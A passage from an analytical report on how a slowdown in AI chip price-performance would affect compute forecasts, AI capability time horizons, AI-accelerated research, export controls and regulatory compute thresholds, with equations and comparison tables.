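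After the reversion date, however, compute returns to the same older trend in every case, which is hard to reconcile with the slowest case. If computation per dollar doubled every 3.6 years and budgets grew with the economy at 3 percent a year, compute would double about every 37 months, but the forecast has it doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI acknowledges that Moore's law might break down, which would make growth slower. The model describes the end of the spending boom, with chips still improving afterwards.

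Its median for the largest training run is 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 (range 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹) and 2.6 × 10³² FLOP in 2040 (range 1.9 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁴). The 2040 median is a hundred times the figure from Cotra's original inputs. Scharre's constrained case, carried forward with the same formulas, gives only about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The medians still double about every 14 months in the 2070s, but under the published formula the doubling time should be close to 20 months by then. The projection was also too low within three years. Its range for 2025 ends at 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The trend line probably started too low, because it runs through a whole set of notable models and the largest ones lie above it.

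### A ceiling inside an economic model

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, caps hardware efficiency, *H*, the amount of computation a dollar's worth of chips can do in a year. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so *H* starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. This estimate assumes the chip runs at full speed all year and leaves out the cost of networking, cooling and electricity.

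*H* then grows according to this rule:

growth rate of *H* = *g* × (log *M* − log *H*) ÷ (log *M* − log *H*₀)

Here *g* is the growth rate without a ceiling, *M* is the ceiling and *H*₀ is the starting value. The fraction is the share of the distance from *H*₀ to *M*, in orders of magnitude, that chips still have to cover. When chips have covered half that distance, they improve at half the rate *g*.

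Users can set the ceiling themselves. At 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, chips have five orders of magnitude to go. Suppose *g* stays constant at a doubling every 2.1 years. The solution is then:

orders of magnitude gained after *t* years = 5 × (1 − e^(−0.143*t*/5))

With the ceiling, chips improve 4.7-fold in 5 years and 56-fold in 15, compared with 5.2-fold and 140-fold without it. Cotra's curve shows no slowdown for decades, whereas this one starts to slow in the first year, even with a ceiling 100,000 times above today's chips. The ceiling's exact height matters little, since making it ten times lower or higher changes the 15-year gain to 46-fold or 64-fold.

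A rough check on electricity costs suggests that 10²³ is a reasonable limit. *GATE* assumes that conventional circuits can do at most 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, based on an estimate by Ho and colleagues. At that efficiency, 10²³ operations need about 7 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 70 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Every dollar of chips would therefore use about 70 cents of electricity a year, or about $2 over three years. Electricity would then cost more than the hardware, so cheaper chips would save the owner little.

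Cotra's maximum of 10²⁴ operations per dollar does worse on the same check, because the electricity alone would cost about $7. Reaching that level would require much cheaper power or a different kind of computer. Cotra expected that new technology, perhaps optical computing, would eventually allow progress beyond the limits of silicon.

*GATE* has a second limit, based on heat, on the world's total computation. It multiplies the maximum operations per joule by 1 percent of the solar energy that the Earth receives in a year, which gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. A hundred million H100s could do about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year, so this limit does not affect forecasts for 2030 or 2040.

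The more useful part for the next two decades is that *g* depends on research:

*g* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

With φ above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder, and more research spending partly offsets this. A fall in investment therefore slows chip progress in the model, an effect the other forecasts can't show. The model also applies software improvements to every installed chip but hardware improvements only to new ones. Installed chips lose about 30 percent of their capacity a year to failures and obsolescence, so a slowdown in chip design would take several years to fully affect the installed stock.

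### Short forecasts and other bottlenecks

Forecasts that cover only a few years usually assume that chips improve steadily. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the supply of AI computing power behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development. Dean estimated that chips would improve 1.35-fold a year and chip production would grow 1.65-fold, increasing the world's stock of AI computing power about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.

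The 1.35-fold figure measures speed per unit of silicon area. Dean expected NVIDIA's Rubin to be six times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers with 2.4 times the die area, or a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area over three years. Dean's estimate of the full cost of owning an H100's worth of computing power falls at almost the same pace, from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production in this forecast. Dean expected capacity for each to double every year but reduced this by a factor of 1.2 because manufacturing was getting harder. Wafers were plentiful, since AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. Dean also assumed that AI would help design chips by 2027, but only enough to raise the average chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100's efficiency.

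NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a third below Dean's figure. Each of its two dies is about twice as fast as an H100. The gain is closer to 2.0-fold than to the 2.5-fold Dean expected.

After 2027, Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. This makes chip progress more important. Until 2027 better chips provide 37 percent of the growth in new computing power, measured in logarithms, and afterwards they provide 57 percent. Dean's forecast stops in 2027, but extending the later rates shows the difference:

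| | Annual output in 2030, relative to 2027 | Annual output in 2040, relative to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving 1.35-fold a year | 4.8 times | 900 times |
| Chips stop improving after 2027 | 2.0 times | 18 times |

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Dean used for estimates of how many chips each company owned, also looked for the tightest constraint. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 and that electric power would be the first limit on going further. Leaving out a slowdown in price-performance is defensible over such a short period but becomes risky when the forecast is extended into the 2030s.

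### When the compute trend drowns out the chips

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) projected that a single training run would soon cost more than US GDP. The projected date barely changed when they tried different rates of chip progress. The middle column below shows their published dates. The last column repeats the calculation from the same starting cost, with compute doubling at the rate Scharre later used.

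| Computation per dollar | Compute doubles every 3.4 months | Compute doubles every 7.0 months |
|---|---|---|
| Never improves | June 2026 | 2031 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 | 2033 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 | 2035 |

Varying the chip assumptions across their whole range shifts the result by 11 months if compute doubles every 3.4 months, and by four years if it doubles every 7 months. With the 3.4-month doubling, almost any hardware assumption would have given about the same result, because compute grows by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year and chips that double every two years supply only 0.15 orders of magnitude of that growth.

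Lohn and Musser's starting point was also hypothetical. It was the model that the trend predicted for the end of 2021, which would have used about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $450 million. GPT-3, from 2020, had used less than half a percent as much compute. Lohn and Musser pointed out that developers might already have fallen behind the trend. The small differences between the dates in their forecast are not good evidence that chip progress matters little.

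Their evidence for slow chip progress also resembles the evidence that misled Hobbhahn. They noted that, at cloud rental prices, an A100 offered only 5 percent more 32-bit speed per dollar than the 2017 V100. They knew that NVIDIA had made training two to three times faster by lowering precision, but thought such techniques would soon reach their limits.

### The same chips under different rules

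The forecasts above start from different rates and years, so the effects of their rules are hard to compare. In the next table, price-performance doubles every 2.1 years from the start of 2025 until a rule changes that rate.

| Rule | Gain by 2030 | Gain by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 5.2 times | 140 times |
| Logistic curve with Cotra's distant ceiling | 5.2 times | 140 times |
| *GATE*'s rule, with a ceiling 100,000 times the starting level | 4.7 times | 56 times |
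| Rate halves in 2030 | 5.2 times | 27 times |
| Straight-line taper from 2027 to 2035 | 4.3 times | 7.2 times |
| Hard stop at the start of 2031 | 5.2 times | 7.2 times |

The table has no row for reversion to an older trend because that approach applies to total compute and lets chips keep improving. Before 2031, the taper gives developers somewhat less performance than the hard stop does. The distant ceiling is indistinguishable from no slowdown, so a forecaster who includes one has not really allowed for slower chips before mid-century.

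### What a slowdown scenario needs to specify

A curve is more informative when the forecaster states its cause, because the cause determines which quantity should slow down. If transistors stop shrinking, speed per chip levels off first, but prices may keep falling for the reasons Cotra gave. If wafers run short, as Dean expected after 2027, chips can keep improving while buyers get fewer of them and pay more. Readers can also check a stated cause against evidence such as TSMC's production capacity. The superforecasters' figure of 4.1 years combines physics, war and recession, so no single event could confirm or refute it.

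A forecast of when chip progress will slow should give a range of dates with probabilities. If a forecaster gives the hard stop in 2031 a 30 percent chance and otherwise expects no slowdown, chips improve 7.2-fold by 2040 with the stop and 140-fold without it. Averaging the two in orders of magnitude gives 58-fold, which happens in neither case, and someone planning a data centre or a regulation would want to know about both. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla attached explicit weights to their dates and published a notebook in which readers can replace them. Their weights look too pessimistic now, but readers can judge that because the weights are explicit.

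The part that forecasters most often leave out is how spending responds to slower chips. In the 2022 Epoch AI projection, slower chips bring forward the year in which budgets run out, but budgets don't change in response. In *GATE*, investors do react, and rapid expansion is expensive. The modellers consider settings in which costs rise faster than the square of the rate of investment. In those settings, if chips fell sevenfold behind the old trend and the whole industry tried to compensate by buying seven times as many, the bill would rise by much more than a factor of seven.

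## What would slower chip progress mean for AI capabilities and policy?

AI progress may slow less than compute growth does, because algorithms can improve too. In the constrained CNAS case, training compute rises 10,000-fold by 2036, but effective compute rises about 10-billion-fold once algorithmic gains are included. That result depends on Scharre's assumption that algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every 8.4 months even when compute growth slows.

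### Would algorithms keep improving?

Scarce compute could push researchers to work harder on algorithms, as Scharre notes, but it could also slow their progress. A lab with plenty of compute can reach a new level of performance by scaling up, see quickly what works, and then look for a way to get the same result with less compute. If this is part of why algorithms have improved so fast, slower chip improvement would slow algorithmic progress too.

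We can estimate the effect of this second possibility by assuming that algorithmic efficiency grows in fixed proportion to compute. In Scharre's trends, efficiency grows by 0.430 orders of magnitude a year and compute by 0.516, a ratio of 0.83. In the constrained case, compute rises by 4 orders of magnitude by 2036, so efficiency would rise by 3.3 instead of 6. Effective compute would then be about 20 million times GPT-4's, roughly 1/500 of Scharre's figure.

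Slower chip progress also has a larger effect under this assumption. It cuts training compute in 2036 sixfold and effective compute 27-fold. Scharre's main finding, a millionfold rise in effective compute, is less affected, with the rise arriving in about 2031 instead of 2029.

### Task length and compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) based their forecast on a link between compute and AI capability. They measured capability by "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure and found that the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

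The model consists of two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. *F* can be any smooth function. The constant β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. The argument then goes as follows:

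1. Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so *A* settles into growing λ/β times as fast as *E*. With compute growing as quickly as it has, this takes only months.
2. The time horizon therefore grows at a rate of γ × (growth of *C* + λ/β × growth of *E*). Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same.
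3. If developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate *g*, and the time horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.
4. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant as well.

If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

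Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the tasks a model can complete about 2.8 times longer if nothing else changes. But OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so tenfold more compute came with almost tenfold longer tasks. The remaining factor of about 3.5 came from better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, those algorithms came from more experiments, which also need compute, so a compute slowdown eventually reduces the gains from both training compute and algorithms.

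### How good is the evidence?

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

A single slope roughly fit the data, accounting for 91 percent of the variation within the groups across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. Adjusting for models that had too much or too little training data for their size raised this to 95 percent. But the lines flattened somewhat at the top, and most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

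The comparison also covers only half of the model. Algorithms are the same within a family, so it can't show that more experiments produce better algorithms. That claim depends on a standard economic model of research and on the fact that compute and time horizons rose together. But they would also have risen together if the better algorithms had come from the labs' growing research staff.

Whitfill and colleagues tried adding researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. But this version counts human researchers, whose number can't suddenly jump.

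### The delays

Whitfill and colleagues based the forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so the slowdown comes entirely from slower growth in spending.

If chip progress slows, AI agents would complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80 percent time horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more for the same reason.

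The delays are longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. In a forecast with diminishing returns to compute, AI reaches 50 percent reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

The model needs only the growth rate of compute, so it also applies to a chip slowdown. The table uses the spending paths from the excursion that starts at the end of 2026, and assumes that 4.5-fold growth in compute corresponds to the time horizon doubling every seven months.

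| Growth in spending per year | Chips | Growth in compute per year | Time for tasks to get ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02-fold | On trend | 4.5-fold | 1.9 years |
| 3.02-fold | No improvement | 3.0-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1.68-fold | On trend | 2.5-fold | 3.2 years |
| 1.68-fold | No improvement | 1.7-fold | 5.6 years |
| None | On trend | 1.5-fold | 7.3 years |
| None | No improvement | None | No steady growth |

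A complete stop in chip progress adds eight months to the wait if spending triples every year, and almost two and a half years if spending grows at the industry's pace. In the last row, algorithms can still improve, but more and more slowly.

Newer data are hard to reconcile with the model's starting assumption. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons are now growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models, though it found no acceleration on one of its four measures. If growth in training compute did not accelerate to match, γ has not been constant.

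The faster growth may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of compute. A one-time shift would leave the long-run link intact, but it would still make the forecast's dates too late and probably shorten the delays, because AI agents would pass more of the milestones before 2028.

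### AI systems as researchers

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. As they state, this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. The forecast is valid only while compute is the main bottleneck.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

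Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure.

Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger speedup in research. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast (3.2 times with Scharre's growth rates). Researchers' work would have to speed up even more, because research also needs compute for experiments and ideas get harder to find. Cotra puts that speedup at very roughly 10-fold. Cotra now works at METR but did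 not take part in the assessment.

If that is right, labour matters far more than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, and AI labour can grow much faster than a company's staff. But Anthropic may simply have run more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below half.

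Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. After five years without chip progress, a lab with the same budget would have 7.3 times less research compute than on trend. As a rough estimate, the model implies that the lab's algorithms would improve about 2.4 times more slowly, unless it had about five times as much research labour. AI systems might be able to supply that extra labour, but they also run on chips, so a higher cost per operation would make both the experiments and the AI researchers more expensive.

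The METR assessment weakens the case for strict proportionality but does not show that labs could do without better chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most useful part of the assessment for judging the effects of a hardware slowdown.

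### Export controls

When Scharre wrote in March 2024, American officials expected to keep the performance limit on AI chips sold to China fixed. The gap between permitted and leading chips would then widen as leading chips improved.

Scharre estimated the cost of being cut off by supposing that an actor could get no chip better than NVIDIA's A100 of 2020. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, the same computation costs that actor more by a factor of:

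2^(years since 2020 ÷ 2.1)

The estimate is about 2 in 2022, almost 4 in 2024, 5 in 2025 and 10 in 2027. It assumes perfect enforcement and no progress by Chinese chipmakers, which makes it too high. It also assumes that buyers can make up for old chips by using more of them, though connecting huge numbers of slow chips is a serious engineering problem.

If leading chips stop improving, the penalty stops growing. The table applies Scharre's slowdown, from 2027 to 2035, to this calculation, a step Scharre did not take. The last two columns convert the penalty into the years of algorithmic progress needed to offset it, at 8.4 months per doubling.

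| Year | Penalty, chips on trend | Penalty, chips slowing | Lag, chips on trend | Lag, chips slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 times | 10 times | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 2030 | 27 times | 20 times | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 2033 | 73 times | 30 times | 4.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2036 | 197 times | 33 times | 5.3 years | 3.5 years |

A 33-fold penalty is still crippling for anyone trying to match the frontier. But if leading chips stopped improving, Chinese chipmakers would have a fixed target. If their chips doubled in price-performance every 2.1 years, they would close a 33-fold gap in under 11 years. American, Japanese and Dutch controls on manufacturing equipment aim to prevent that, and they would then matter more than the limits on chips.

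Smuggling would also become more worthwhile. A banned chip loses much of its value within a few years if better ones keep coming out, but in this scenario a chip smuggled into China in 2035 would remain as good as any on the market.

The lag in years also depends on algorithmic progress. If slower compute growth halved the pace of that progress, a 33-fold cost penalty would take seven years to offset instead of 3.5. The restricted actor would then be more years behind than if chips had stayed on trend, even though its cost penalty would be smaller.

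### Thresholds and the spread of older capabilities

Scharre also projected the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the Biden administration's reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order that set it in January 2025, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed threshold. Such a run cost about $155 million in 2024 and would cost $30 million in 2029 if chips kept improving on trend. More developers can therefore afford to exceed the threshold each year, even if none of them raises its budget.

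The cost of matching an older model's capabilities falls much faster than the cost of computation, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Together, hardware and algorithmic improvements cut the cost about 1,000-fold in five years. Without hardware improvement, the same reduction would take seven years.

Suppose chips stop improving at the start of 2027, while algorithms keep improving at the usual rate and everyone can use them. Over the next four years, chips would have cut costs by a factor of 2^(4 ÷ 2.1), or 3.7, had they stayed on trend. Algorithms still cut the cost of matching an old model by a factor of 2^(48 ÷ 8.4), or about 52. The table covers two targets, a run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP and a model as capable as one that cost $1 billion in 2027.

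| Target and hardware | Cost in 2027 | Cost in 2031, chips on trend | Cost in 2031, chips stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, newest chips | $58 million | $15 million | $58 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 2020 chips | $580 million | $580 million | $580 million |
| Matching the $1 billion model, newest chips | $1 billion | $5 million | $19 million |
| Matching the $1 billion model, 2020 chips | $10 billion | $190 million | $190 million |

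An actor restricted to 2020 chips pays the same in 2031 whether or not leading chips stall. If they do stall, its disadvantage is 10-fold instead of 38-fold only because everyone else's hardware has stopped getting cheaper.

For a regulator, the chip stall keeps smaller developers below the 10²⁶ threshold for longer. It does much less to contain the capabilities of the $1 billion model, since it delays the point at which a well-funded start-up could match them for $19 million by about 12 months.

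Slower algorithmic progress would limit the spread of AI capabilities more than slower chip progress would. If efficiency improved at half the usual rate, matching the $1 billion model in 2031 would cost about $140 million on the newest chips and $1.4 billion on 2020 chips. The spread of capabilities therefore depends heavily on whether slower chip progress also slows algorithmic progress.

How quickly capabilities spread also depends on secrecy. Open-source developers needed 14 months to release an equivalent of GPT-3 and seven months for GPT-3.5, but leading companies have since published less about their methods. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI systems speed up research mainly inside such companies, algorithms could improve quickly at the frontier while older capabilities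 spread slowly.

A chip slowdown would also make FLOP a worse guide to what a model can do. In the constrained CNAS case, effective compute grows about 50-fold between 2033 and 2036, but a regulator who counted only operations would see less than a threefold rise.

Scharre describes three ways regulators can manage a compute threshold. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, they can raise it as compute grows, which they would need to do less often if chip progress stalled. They can lower it if models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP turn out to be dangerous, since better algorithms will let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Or they can leave it unchanged so that it covers later, more efficient models. On Scharre's trend, algorithms need about five years to improve enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run to match an earlier 10²⁸ FLOP one. If algorithms improved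 at half that pace, it would take more than nine years.

All three options apply to the compute used to train a single model and leave out the experiments behind it. If Tadepalli is right that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the case for limiting research compute as well is stronger. A stall in chip progress would make such a limit easier to administer, because the number of chips a company owns would remain a good measure of its computing power for years.
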